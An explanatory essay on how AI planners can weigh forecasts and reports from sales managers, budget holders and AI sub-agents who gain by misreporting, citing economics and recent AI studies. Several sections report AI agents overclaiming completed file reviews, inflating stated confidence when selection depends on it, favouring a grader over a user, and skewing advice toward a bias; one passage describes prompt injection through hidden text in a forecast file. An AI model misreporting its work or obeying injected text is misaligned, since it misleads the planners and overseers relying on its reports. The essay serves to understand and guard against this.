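# How AI planners should weigh reports from people and AI agents who gain by misreporting

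## The problem of relying on interested informants

Organisations base their plans on reports. The writer of a report usually knows more about their part of the business than the planner does, and may gain if the planner believes something false. Economists, accountants and operations researchers have studied this problem for decades, in firms and in planned economies. It now also affects AI systems that make plans.

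A manufacturer might give an AI system three jobs. Every month, the system sets production using regional managers' sales forecasts. Once a year, it divides an investment budget among the divisions based on what each expects its projects to earn. It also assigns analysis and programming tasks to other AI agents and chooses whose output to use. This system is the *planner*, which receives reports and makes or recommends decisions based on them. An *informant* is any person, team or AI agent whose report the planner uses. A *sub-agent* is an AI agent that does part of a task and reports back. An informant's *private information* is what it knows that the planner cannot observe directly. A *report* is whatever the informant sends in about that information, such as a sales figure, a probability or an account of work done.

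An AI system can realistically be given such decisions. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players of the Beer Game with language-model agents. The game is a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order. In the best configuration, the agents' costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams. Information is uneven in the game too, since only the retailer sees what customers buy. But all the players share the goal of minimizing the whole chain's total cost, so nobody gains by misleading anyone else, which is rarely the case in firms.

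### Who gains from a wrong figure, and who pays

Take production first. The manager of the northern region expects to sell 100 units. A unit costs €10 to make, a leftover unit fetches €6, and any unit the firm is short of has to come from a special run at €16 (the prices are invented). Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, writes the cost of a mismatch in these terms. With production $Q$, demand $X$, unit cost $c$, salvage price $p$ and emergency cost $c'$, the planner wants the $Q$ that minimises

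$$E\big[(c-p)\max(Q-X,0)+(c'-c)\max(X-Q,0)\big]$$

Here each surplus unit costs the firm €4 and each missing one €6.

Suppose the manager's bonus depends on sales volume. The manager then fears running out of stock and forecasts sales of 140 units. The planner makes 140, the region sells 100, and the firm loses €160 on the forty leftover units. The manager pays none of it. The University of Cologne's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy*, a summary of research by Lisa Scheele and colleagues, gives this as one reason companies' demand forecasts so often run high.

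If the forecast instead sets the manager's sales quota, the manager gains by forecasting too low rather than too high. The manager writes 70, easily beats the quota, and leaves the firm to make thirty units on the special run, at €180 more than planned production would have cost. SAS's *Gaming the forecast* (2014), a blog post from a software company, jokingly advises salespeople to do both by sending the high number to the supply planners and the low one to sales management.

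In a budget round, a division that wants money overstates what its project will earn. Suppose Division A expects a profit of €1.1 million but reports €1.5 million, and so takes the last of the money from Division B, which honestly reported €1.3 million. The firm loses €0.2 million, the difference between the two projects' true expected profits, rather than the €0.4 million by which A exaggerated. If B's project had been worth only €1 million, A's exaggeration would have cost the firm nothing. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes the same contest among American cities whose transit projects compete for limited federal grants, where a city that presents its project soberly may lose the money to another.

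Sub-agents can compete in this way too, but they report confidence instead of profit. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a coordinator that collects contributions from six AI agents, each with a stated probability that the contribution is good, and forwards two of them. An agent that overstates its confidence can displace a better contribution, which makes the final answer worse. The agent gains selection and whatever the operator has attached to it, such as influence over the decision. A sub-agent also has a fuller record of what it did than the planner has. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on reviewing sets of files. Of the runs that skipped files, 80.4% ended in a report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the skipped files.

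### What counts as a misreport

A *misreport* is a report that differs from what the informant believes, made because the informant gains from the difference. *Inflation* is reporting a higher figure than one believes, as the manager does with 140. *Sandbagging* is reporting a lower one, usually to get an easy target. A report is judged against the informant's belief, so the manager who expected 100 still misreported even if the northern region happens to sell 140. An older term from the forecasting trade, "game playing", also depends on intention. *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains* (Mello, 2009) uses it for deliberate manipulation of a forecasting process to gain personal, group or corporate advantage.

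An AI agent's intentions are hard to establish. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by counting an overclaim whenever the agent's final response contradicts the record of its actions. This measure is clear, but it includes careless errors as well as deliberate misreporting.

A rule for using reports is *incentive-compatible* if each informant does best under it by reporting truthfully. Neither of the manager's two pay schemes meets this condition. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, traces the idea to a planned economy in which production units know what they could produce but the central planner does not. The units withhold this information because a less demanding plan is easier for them. Arrow adds that a firm has much the same problem when it decentralises.

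### What else a forecast of 140 can mean

Suppose the northern region's manager forecasts sales of 140 and actual sales are 100. A planner that concludes the manager lied will often be wrong, and will then try to fix the wrong problem.

The manager may have reasonably believed that demand would be 140 units, then lost a large customer. Random errors like this go in both directions and roughly cancel over many forecasts, so the planner should accept the forecast and allow for error when choosing how much to make. If each surplus unit costs €4 and each unit of shortage costs €6, the cheapest quantity is the one with a 6/(4+6), or 60%, chance of covering demand, which is a little above the middle of the range the manager expects. Docking the manager's pay for bad luck would mostly teach the manager to hedge.

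Alternatively, the manager may have believed the sales forecast of 140 but had poor reason to. Psychologists call one common form of this the planning fallacy: people forecast from the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans have turned out. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount, students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted. A bonus for accuracy would probably do little, since the manager already thinks the figure is accurate. The planner can instead correct the forecast using the record of comparable cases. If forecasts for similar product launches have been 1.4 times actual sales, the planner divides 140 by 1.4 and makes 100. The UK Department for Transport has adjusted construction budgets in a similar way, adding 15% to the estimate for a road and 40% for a railway when the funder will accept a 50% chance of an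 overrun.

If the forecast comes from an AI model, the problem may be miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and how often the events occur. Suppose the model assigns 90% to sales reaching 140, but events it rated at 90% in the past happened only 60% of the time. The planner can then read every 90% as 60%. This correction works only while the mismatch stays constant, and Zhou and colleagues found that it changes once something depends on the stated number. They held each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model for its confidence again under different payoffs. When stated confidence determined selection, it was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than in a neutral repeat of the question. The evidence had not changed, so a stable miscalibration cannot explain the rise. Strictly, the initial confidence is also an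 answer from the model, so the experiment compares two statements, but this is the comparison that matters to a planner because it only ever sees statements.

The file with the forecast may also contain a line in white type telling any AI reader to ignore the other regions and schedule 140 units. Security engineers call this prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV whose hidden text tells the screening system to approve the candidate. Language models make no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent such attacks. Doubting the sender's motives does not stop them, because the hidden text does not work by persuasion. Protection has to come from the design of the system around the model. For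 example, ordinary software can cap any production order, or the planner can be denied access to the ordering system while it reads outsiders' documents.

The remaining problem is the misreport. The manager believed the figure was 100 but reported 140 because a full warehouse protects the bonus. Holding spare stock would only add to the surplus. Dividing the report by 1.4 works only until the manager learns of it and reports 196, which the planner converts back to 140, so any solution has to address the manager's motive for misreporting.

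These cases are hard to tell apart, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede for honest delusion and deception. One clue is whether the errors follow the incentives. In a study they cite of 234 transport projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were reported as a main cause of inaccuracy for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants, while roads draw on block funding. But planners also build more roads than railways and so get more practice at forecasting them, which could also explain some of the difference. The experiment that held confidence fixed gives clearer evidence because only the payoff changed.

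### Hidden knowledge and hidden effort

A sales manager both predicts sales and helps to produce them. Arrow distinguishes hidden information, where the informant has observed something the planner has not, from hidden action, where the planner cannot see what the informant does. These problems are more commonly known by the insurance terms *adverse selection* and *moral hazard*. Adverse selection occurs when customers who know they are bad risks buy more cover at a given price, and moral hazard occurs when policyholders grow careless about fire once insured.

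Chen's salesperson presents both problems at once. Sales are

$$X = a + \theta + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the salesperson's effort, $\theta$ the state of the market in the territory and $\varepsilon$ random noise. The salesperson knows $\theta$ and chooses $a$. The firm sees only $X$. Leaving noise aside, sales of 100 might come from a rich territory worth 80 and an effort worth 20, or from a poor territory worth 50 and an effort worth 50. To reward effort fairly the firm needs a quota that fits the territory, only the salesperson knows the territory, and a salesperson whom the firm asks about it will give the lowest forecast that seems safe. A flat salary would remove the reason to lie and the reason to work along with it.

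The same distinction applies to a sub-agent's report. How likely its answer is to be right is hidden knowledge, and whether it opened all the files is hidden effort. A planner that gets its sub-agents to report their confidence honestly still needs a way to get them to read all the files.

### What a planner can do

A planner faced with an interested report can read it sceptically, change what the informant gains from it, or check it.

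Reading sceptically means *discounting*, or correcting a report for the informant's likely motive before using it. The planner needs a fair idea of what the informant wants, but nobody's cooperation. Discounting works poorly when a manager anticipates the correction and writes 196 to offset it. It can also distort honest reports. If the manager expects 140 and sells 140, a planner that cut the figure to 100 is forty units short, at a cost of €240. AI planners also may not discount well. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, found that language models weighed a speaker's motives sensibly in simple staged cases but much less well in real sponsored adverts.

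Changing what an informant gains by misreporting addresses the cause of the problem. The firm might pay the manager for accuracy, or on forecast and sales together, as in a scheme by Gonik that Chen analyses and that IBM used in Brazil. Honest reports obtained this way usually have a price. Arrow gives the example of a utility whose keenest customers can pretend to be less keen. To stop them, the utility has to leave them some of the surplus it could have taken if it had known who they were. Similarly, a salesperson in a rich territory will want something in return for admitting that it is rich.

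An *audit* checks a report against evidence or the outcome, which takes resources. Monthly sales figures arrive soon enough to be used this way. But large infrastructure projects usually take 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to the start of operations, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, and by then the politicians who promoted them may well have left office. The firm also never learns what Division B's rejected project would have earned, so it can't check that forecast against the outcome. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their setting by auditing a random sample of all contributions, including those the coordinator rejected. Audits deter misreporting only if a bad result has consequences, so checking reports overlaps with changing what informants gain by misreporting.

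### How an AI planner differs from a manager

A manager with five regional heads learns over the years that one of them always asks for too much, whereas an AI planner can apply one rule to thousands of reports. If the firm keeps records, the planner can estimate how far each kind of report tends to stray from the truth and correct all of them alike. But a flaw in the rule affects every report, and any informant who finds the flaw can exploit it.

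A regional head may be able to send an AI planner the same request two hundred times with slightly different numbers and note which ones succeed, which would be impossible with a human boss. An informant with a copy of the same model could do this in private. David C expects attackers to refine their attempts this way and recommends logging enough to notice the failed ones. A run of near-identical forecasts from one region would deserve the same attention. Where the planner accepts resubmissions, sending the same forecast again may also work, because the agents that Long and colleagues tested could place quite different orders when the same situation was run again.

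The economic theory mostly assumes that a principal sets the informants' rewards. Arrow complained that it described these rewards only in money, although dismissal, reputation and professional ethics also strongly influence people in practice. An AI planner that recommends a production figure often controls neither pay nor these other incentives, but it may still decide how much weight to give an informant's next report, whose work goes forward, and which reports someone should check. It is unclear what would count as payment for a sub-agent. Zhou and colleagues propose a mechanism that rewards agents in units of utility and assumes that they maximise it, but whether such a reward influences a deployed agent depends on its training and instructions.

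## How sales teams and budget holders distort their reports

Whether an informant reports too high or too low depends on how the planner will use the figure. This is true of cost estimates as well as the northern region's sales forecast. A department head asking for next year's budget pads the estimate, because spare money makes the year easier. Someone promoting a project that still needs approval understates the cost and overstates the return. *Games Managers Play at Budget Time*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, says persuasive managers commonly win funding for projects whose own numbers are unfavorable. The UK Department for Transport's uplift for railways corrects for cost estimates that are too low, so a planner that applied it to a padded departmental budget would make the error worse.

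Padding also leads finance offices to cut requests, which encourages more padding. If the finance office routinely takes off 10%, a new department head who honestly asks for €900,000 gets €810,000 and learns to ask for €1 million.

*The cultural roots of forecasting failures*, in Supply Chain Management Review, reports that most supply chains have at least two forecasts and sometimes four or five. Firms give shareholders a cautious forecast and commit internally to a higher one, and some add others to support their reward systems.

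### One forecast with two uses

Often, though, a firm uses one number for several purposes. According to the magazine Strategic Finance, sales managers typically give production managers a single figure for expected sales. Operations uses it to plan materials, labour and equipment, and finance uses it to build projections. If the firm also sets quotas from that figure, the sales manager has reasons both to overstate and to understate it.

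A small model shows which way the manager will go. Suppose the firm stocks exactly the forecast $F$, the region can sell only what is in stock, and $F$ is also the quota. The manager earns $a$ for each unit sold and loses $b$ for each unit short of the quota. With demand $X$ and sales $S=\min(X,F)$, the manager's pay is

$$aS - b(F-S)$$

Raising the forecast by one unit brings in $a$ if demand turns out higher than $F$ and costs $b$ if it doesn't. The manager therefore raises the forecast until

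$$P(X\le F)=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Say the manager thinks any demand between 60 and 140 equally likely. With $a$ at €9 and $b$ at €1, the best forecast for the manager is 132. Swap the two rates and it is 68. If they are equal it is 100, which happens to be honest. So a planner that knows only that sales managers have an interest in the forecast can't tell which way to correct it. It needs both rates. (Gonik's bonus scheme sets rates of this kind on purpose.)

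Departments with different aims can also produce rival forecasts. Oliva and Watson (2006), in *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, describe a consumer electronics maker they call Leitax, where sales, operations and finance each made their own forecast. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the departments passed around spreadsheets with unexplained assumptions and exchanged other information in hallways. Oliva and Watson blame blind spots as well as incentives, and report that a process for agreeing on one forecast helped with both. It is therefore hard to say how much of the benefit came from restraining self-interest and how much from people seeing each other's information.

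### Orders placed to secure supply

Chip manufacturing offers unusually detailed evidence of what happens when buyers can use forecasts to secure suppliers' capacity. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) followed 3,031 orders from one large chipmaker to 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost an average of about $1.4 million. The chipmaker usually commits to a purchase only three to six months before it wants delivery, which is less time than a supplier needs to build the machine. So it sends non-binding "soft orders" earlier, sometimes two years or more ahead, and hopes suppliers will start work on them.

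The chipmaker can cancel a soft order freely, but an hour's delay in installing capacity may cost it more than $100,000, so it gains by ordering more machines than it expects to need. In the end, 53.2% of the soft orders became purchases.

Inflation may not explain all the rest. A chipmaker also cancels when demand for chips falls or when its existing machines prove more productive than expected, and the supplier can't verify either reason. How the two sides treated each other is more informative. Suppliers who had seen more cancellations delivered later, by an estimated 1.59 days for each extra percentage point in the cancellation rate. Delays were also longer when the whole industry was busy. The chipmaker cancelled more of its orders with suppliers who had delivered late.

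Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this as tit for tat. A general fall in chip demand wouldn't explain why late suppliers lost more orders than others, although the chipmaker may have lost confidence in them. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated that such a supplier acted as though, compared with a delay, a cancellation cost about twice as much and holding stock about three times as much. A supplier this cautious starts late even on orders the buyer intends to honour, which gives the buyer more reason to inflate the next one.

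### Moving deals between periods

A planner can compare forecasts with actual sales, but the informant may be able to move the actual sales as well.

Many software companies pay a commission rate that rises with the salesperson's total for the quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first €1 million and 10% on anything above it. Two €1 million deals earn the salesperson €100,000 in commission if they close in separate quarters and €150,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson can offer the second customer €100,000 off to sign early and still earn €40,000 more than by waiting. The firm loses the discount and pays the extra commission.

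*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) measures how much a large software vendor lost when its salespeople timed deals to earn more. The data cover nearly 8,000 deals, averaging about $350,000, which 412 salespeople closed over seven years (Kwak, 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*). For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much larger discounts were when the timing favoured the salesperson. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

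Executives chasing quarterly results may well contribute to the discounts. A reader with 25 years in the industry told Kwak that they are the main cause, noting that they have to approve large discounts. But end-of-quarter pressure falls on everyone, so it doesn't explain why discounts should track what each salesperson personally gains from the date a deal closes.

A sales manager who brings orders forward distorts the sales record that the planner uses. If the northern region's customers want 100 units a month and the manager moves twenty of January's orders into December, the record shows 120 for December and 80 for January. A December forecast of 120 then looks accurate. Production that follows these figures will rise and fall even though demand is steady.

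Sharp thresholds make such moves especially profitable. *Threshold Incentives and the Sales Hockey Stick* (Sohoni, Bassamboo and colleagues, 2007) describes a plan under which Chrysler paid dealers $250 per vehicle for reaching 100% of a monthly target and $500 for reaching 110%. If the rate applied to every vehicle sold that month, a dealer with a target of 100 received $27,250 for selling 109 and $55,000 for selling 110, so the last sale added $27,750 to the bonus.

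Some managers go much further. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a heavy-equipment maker that shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time, then finished assembling them in a warehouse there at great expense. Managers at another company shipped fruit baskets that weighed the same as their product and recorded them as sales.

### Why good results can be costly

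A manager may also hold sales back. If this year's sales determine next year's quota, selling 120 against a quota of 100 makes next year harder. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose each quota moves a fraction $k$ of the way from the old quota to actual sales:

$$T_{t+1}=T_t+k(X_t-T_t)$$

The manager earns $b$ for every unit above the quota and loses $b$ for every unit below. An extra sale earns $b$ this year, but it raises next year's quota by $k$, the following year's by $k(1-k)$, and so on, and these increases add up to one unit. A manager who values all years equally therefore gains nothing from the sale. If the manager values each year at 90% of the one before and $k$ is one half, the sale is worth about 18% of $b$. A manager who plans to leave next summer keeps the full $b$, so the ratchet discourages managers who plan to stay.

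Budget holders who leave money unspent may get a smaller budget the next year, since the leftover money suggests that they needed less. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) examined 14.6 million purchases by the US federal government from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies generally lose money that they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year. They made 8.7% of their purchases by value in the final week, almost five times the average for the other weeks. Among 686 large information-technology projects, those that began in that week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality rating.

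An honest agency could produce the same spike. It can't know in March what emergencies will come in August, so it holds some money back and spends what's left before it expires. Liebman and Mahoney build their model on this precaution and treat the ratchet as an additional cause of the spike. Either way, a planner shouldn't take a department's spending in the last month of the fiscal year as evidence of what it needs.

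Letting departments keep what they save seems to reduce year-end spending. The Department of Justice may carry unspent technology money into the next year, and only 3.4% of its technology spending fell in the final week of the year, against 9.3% of its other spending. The estimated reduction due to carry-over, based on a comparison with other agencies, is 9.5 percentage points. The quality of the department's year-end projects didn't fall, though that result rests on few contracts. But carry-over gives departments no reason to save if whoever sets the budget subtracts the savings from next year's allocation.

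### Would it help to stop paying for targets?

Jensen, a financial economist, thinks firms cause most of this distortion themselves. Managers who are paid for reaching a budget target will lie to get an easy one and then do whatever it takes to reach it. Their superiors know this and demand more than they think the managers can deliver. The firm then learns little from the negotiated figures about what its units can do, although the budget was meant to coordinate those units.

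One company in Jensen's account compared five years of plans with results. Net income, which determined bonuses, matched the plan, but revenues and expenses were at least 10% off, and managers often cut research and investment to reach the profit figure. Bargaining over targets also led superiors to dismiss honest information. One division had known for years that it needed to redesign a product for security reasons. Each year it gave this as a reason for a lower target, and its superiors refused. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the redesign could have prevented.

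Managers who pass sales targets down to their staff have interests of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers in 244 firms who were close to their own quotas, which gave them a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and ease their targets. This motive explained 13% to 15% of the cases in which managers kept a weak performer or adjusted that person's quota. A regional head who advises a planner on each salesperson's quota is therefore also an interested party.

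Jensen would keep budgets for planning but stop tying pay to them. A typical plan pays no bonus until a manager reaches perhaps 80% of the target and nothing extra beyond 120%. Jensen would instead pay the same amount for each additional unit of performance, whatever the target was. Managers would then have no threshold to reach by shifting a sale from January to December, and a low target would bring them no extra pay.

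Linear pay does not remove every incentive to lie, however. The northern region's manager forecast 140 because of a bonus on sales volume, and such a bonus can be perfectly linear. A division head who receives a fixed share of profit still gains by exaggerating to win Division B's money. A manager on linear pay can still want a comfortable year, and if the firm resets the rate per unit every year based on past results, the ratchet returns.

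Thresholds may also be worth keeping despite the distortion they cause. In the model of Sohoni and colleagues, a manufacturer earns a higher expected profit by paying a dealer extra above a threshold than by paying a constant margin, because the dealer works harder. The drawback is a rush of sales at the end of the period. To reduce it, they suggest waiting until the last period to set the threshold, using a market indicator that moves with demand. That would suit an AI planner, since the dealer can't influence the indicator or the formula. Kwak's practical objection is that experienced salespeople would take any new pay plan for a pay cut, and some would leave.

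Jensen's evidence is mostly striking cases, many of them frauds. Jensen admits that evidence on the overall cost is thin, and the suggestion that reform could sometimes raise productivity by 50% to 100% is a personal estimate. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) gives narrower support from a randomised study of 294 car dealerships. Some received sales bonuses after reaching their targets, while others received them in advance and had to repay the money if they fell short. Paying in advance appears to have done substantial harm, though the estimates are imprecise. The paper shows that a stronger temptation to game the target can cause such harm.

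### Errors nobody gains from

The largest test suggests that most bad forecasts are not dishonest. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) examines 18,060 sales forecasts made by 6,594 American firms between 2019 and 2024. The firms forecast the revenue that would pass through a payments company's system over the next three months, so the company could supply the true figures. The median firm had two employees, and in nearly all the firms the founder or chief executive made the forecast. These people had no boss to mislead and no quota to lower, and for most of the study they could earn at least $25 by coming within 10% of the right answer.

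Only 18% of the forecasts came that close. On average, they were too high by 16.3% of the midpoint between forecast and outcome, which is like forecasting 118 and selling 100. The owners also underestimated their uncertainty, as 39.4% of outcomes fell outside the range they had called plausible. In one survey, owners put their chance of winning the prize at 63%. Owners outside the trials would have won slightly more often by submitting last quarter's sales as their forecast.

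The researchers then tried four remedies, each on a random part of the sample.

| Before forecasting, owners… | Average optimism | Mean squared error | Forecasts within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| looked up their recent revenue on a dashboard | down 3.7 points | down 0.097, from 0.676 | up 2.0 points, from 17.2% |
| learned of a prize of $0 to $400 for accuracy | down 1.9 points per $100 | no clear change | up 0.9 points per $100, from 16.1% |
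| practised on up to ten imaginary firms | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| set out a range of scenarios with probabilities | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

None of the improvements lasted until the next survey. Owners' errors on the imaginary firms fell by about half as they practised during training, but they then forecast their own revenue no better than before.

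The prizes come closest to a test of motive. The largest one removed about three-quarters of the average optimism, so owners could evidently be more realistic when it paid. Bloom and colleagues suggest that some of them stay optimistic to motivate themselves, their employees or investors. Yet the forecasts hardly became more accurate, because the average optimism accounted for only about 3% of the mean squared error. Most of the error came from differences between firms and from noise.

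A planner who took the same percentage off every forecast would remove very little of the error. The correction could also go wrong when conditions change, because the average forecast was 35% too high in early 2019 but only 5% too high in late 2021. Correcting each informant separately could remove more. Among the 457 firms that answered at least eight times, a firm's average error ranged from 37% too low at the tenth percentile to 51% too high at the ninetieth. Differences between firms' averages accounted for 30% of the variation in errors, but some of that is chance because each firm gave only about nine forecasts. The standard statistical adjustment lowers the share due to stable differences to about 21%.

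Gaming could still be widespread in larger companies, where someone's quota can depend on a forecast. Larger firms also employ professional forecasters more often, which should reduce honest errors.

### What forecasting software changes

A computer model's forecast isn't shaped by anyone's bonus, but a manager who can overwrite it can distort it as easily as their own. In practice, staff often decide the final figure. Fildes and Goodwin (2021) followed a pharmaceutical company for fifteen years. Its managers believed they made extensive use of their statistical forecasting system, but they produced most of their forecasts by overriding it. The study isn't about deliberate distortion, and people override forecasts for good reasons too.

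If the firm locks the figure, the manager can still influence the data behind it. Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025), in *How Salespeople Game the System*, interviewed people in several industries and found salespeople falsifying data and inventing customers. A model trained on the sales team's customer records would also learn from those false entries, and from a sales history full of deals that closed in the wrong quarter. The article recommends using data analytics to catch such behaviour, which is different from using software to replace the forecaster.

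It is unclear whether newer AI forecasting tools reduce gaming in firms. A trial would have to check whether forecasts are still too high where they secure stock and too low where they set a quota. Better accuracy alone wouldn't show this, since a tool can improve accuracy just by removing honest errors of the kind Bloom and colleagues found.

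## AI sub-agents as interested reporters

A sales manager who misreports a forecast gets a bigger bonus or an easier year. An AI sub-agent has no salary, so what it could gain is less obvious. The planner can look at what changes the agent's reports rather than at what the agent wants. Suppose a programming agent calls half-finished work finished when the planner will use reports to choose between agents, but unfinished when nothing depends on the answer. For the planner's purposes, that agent has an interest in what it reports. Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which models stated higher confidence once selection depended on it.

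*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to models that pursue good grades. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores or monitors the model's outputs, usually during training.

### Where a sub-agent's interest comes from

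Sometimes an agent's instructions give it a reason to misreport. The firm's operator might tell six analysis agents to get as many of their analyses as possible into the final plan. An agent that follows this instruction benefits from calling a weak analysis strong. The operator probably didn't intend that, and can fix it by rewriting the instruction.

Training can also give an AI agent a motive to misreport. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If graders often rewarded a programming agent for confidently stating that all the tests had passed, whether or not they had, the agent may keep making that claim at the firm. The operator will not find this motive in the prompt, and adding an instruction to be honest may not remove it.

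Or the agent may work for someone else. Division A could have its own AI agent write the profit estimate for the budget round, with instructions to win the money. If that agent exaggerates the profit, it serves Division A's interest. Because Division A has managers and a budget, the firm can use ordinary incentives, as long as the division passes them on to its agent.

These interests can conflict. In one test that Højmark and colleagues describe, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often such conflicts end that way.

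### The case for using incentive schemes made for people

Suppose a sub-agent believes that its analysis has a probability $\theta$ of being right, and reports $r$. The planner later learns the outcome $x$ and gives the agent a reward $t(r,x)$. The rule is incentive-compatible if, for every possible $\theta$ and $r$,

$$E[t(\theta,x)\mid\theta]\ \ge\ E[t(r,x)\mid\theta]$$

This is a property of the rule alone. To conclude that the agent will actually report $\theta$, the firm has to assume four things about the agent:

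- It has stable aims, so that a rule designed around them today still fits tomorrow.
- It understands how the rule turns reports into rewards.
- It values the reward $t$, rather than something else that the report affects.
- It can work out which report earns the most.

People often fall short of these assumptions too. An agent that meets none of them can still report honestly if training gave it a strong habit of honesty. But in that case the honesty doesn't come from the scheme, so the firm can't expect a better scheme to produce more of it.

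### Do agents understand the rule?

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested AI agents on rules for allocating places without prices, such as those used in school admissions. In the firm from our running example, each division might send an AI agent to rank the engineering teams it wants, and each division would get one team.

Whether a false ranking helps depends on the rule for assigning teams. Suppose Division A wants the data team most, then the web team, then the hardware team. Division B also ranks the data team first, and Division C ranks the web team first and the hardware team second. The firm gives B priority over A for the data team, and A priority over C for the web team.

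Under the Boston rule, which Boston's schools once used, every division applies to its first choice and acceptances are final. B gets the data team and C gets the web team, so A ends up with the hardware team. If A falsely ranks the web team first, it beats C and gets its true second choice. Under *deferred acceptance*, acceptances are provisional until the end. After losing the data team to B, A applies to the web team and displaces C, which then gets the hardware team. A gets the web team with an honest ranking, and no false ranking would get it the data team.

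Hoshino and colleagues tried these and three other rules with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each combination of rule, model, setting and preferences 100 times. In each run, five agents ranked five options. Each agent knew the rule and all five agents' true preferences.

| Rule | Can a false ranking help? | Truthful rankings, AI agents | Truthful rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | never | 95% | about 55% |
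| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which cancels provisional claims that blocked others without helping the claimant | sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Random order, in which each agent in turn takes its favourite remaining option | never | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles, in which agents trade their priorities | never | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | often | lowest of the five | many false rankings |

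For the two versions of deferred acceptance, the AI agents and the people received the same instructions, and the figures cover preferences under which a participant can gain by lying in the adjusted version. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions, so those comparisons are less exact.

Under the Boston rule, agents that misreported often got a better match than they would have if everyone had been truthful. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, they often did worse, even when a profitable false ranking existed. The agents could see their true preferences, but they could still be mistaken about strategy. Under top trading cycles, no false ranking can help, yet Gemini's agents submitted quite a few. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether such agents misunderstood the complicated rules or overthought them.

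The agents mostly understood the simple rules, and better than people did. Some of this may be recall, because their reasoning sometimes named the textbook mechanism and its best strategy unprompted. A firm that invents its own scheme can't count on agents recognizing it, and should explain in the instructions why honesty is the best strategy. The agents told the truth less often when the researchers described the market as one for jobs rather than for schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical. Both models are now old, and GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, so newer models may handle the complicated rules better.

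### Do they value the payoff and find the best report?

An AI adviser can know the truth and still want the planner to do something else. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, turned this situation into a benchmark. The adviser sees a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and sends a short message to a receiver, who then chooses an action $a$. The receiver wants $a$ to equal $\omega$, while the adviser wants it to be higher by a bias $b$. Their payoffs are

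$$U_R=-(a-\omega)^2,\qquad U_S=-(a-\omega-b)^2$$

On a scale from 0 to 200 units of sales, a bias of 0.12 is 24 units, so an adviser that knows demand will be 100 wants the planner to make 124.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, across five levels of bias and 39,569 messages. With no bias, every model reported the number exactly. With a bias, the typical model reported the true number plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the example, the adviser would report 124.

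A planner that knows this habit subtracts 24 and makes 100, so the exaggeration gains the adviser nothing. The researchers' receiver could do this because they had fitted it to messages paired with the true numbers. A planner without such records, or one that doesn't know the adviser's bias, would make 124.

The models had the true number, so the extra 24 units can't be a forecasting error. It is less clear that they were lying, because most messages were bare numbers, and "124" may mean "make 124" rather than "demand will be 124". A planner can avoid the ambiguity by asking separately for expected demand and recommended production.

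An adviser trying to maximise its payoff would have been deliberately vague, because if it gives an exact number with a constant added, the receiver can easily subtract the constant. These models weren't vague, and telling them to maximise their own payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference. Their exaggeration tracked the bias, so the payoff in the prompt clearly affected what they wrote, but they didn't pursue it the way the theory assumes.

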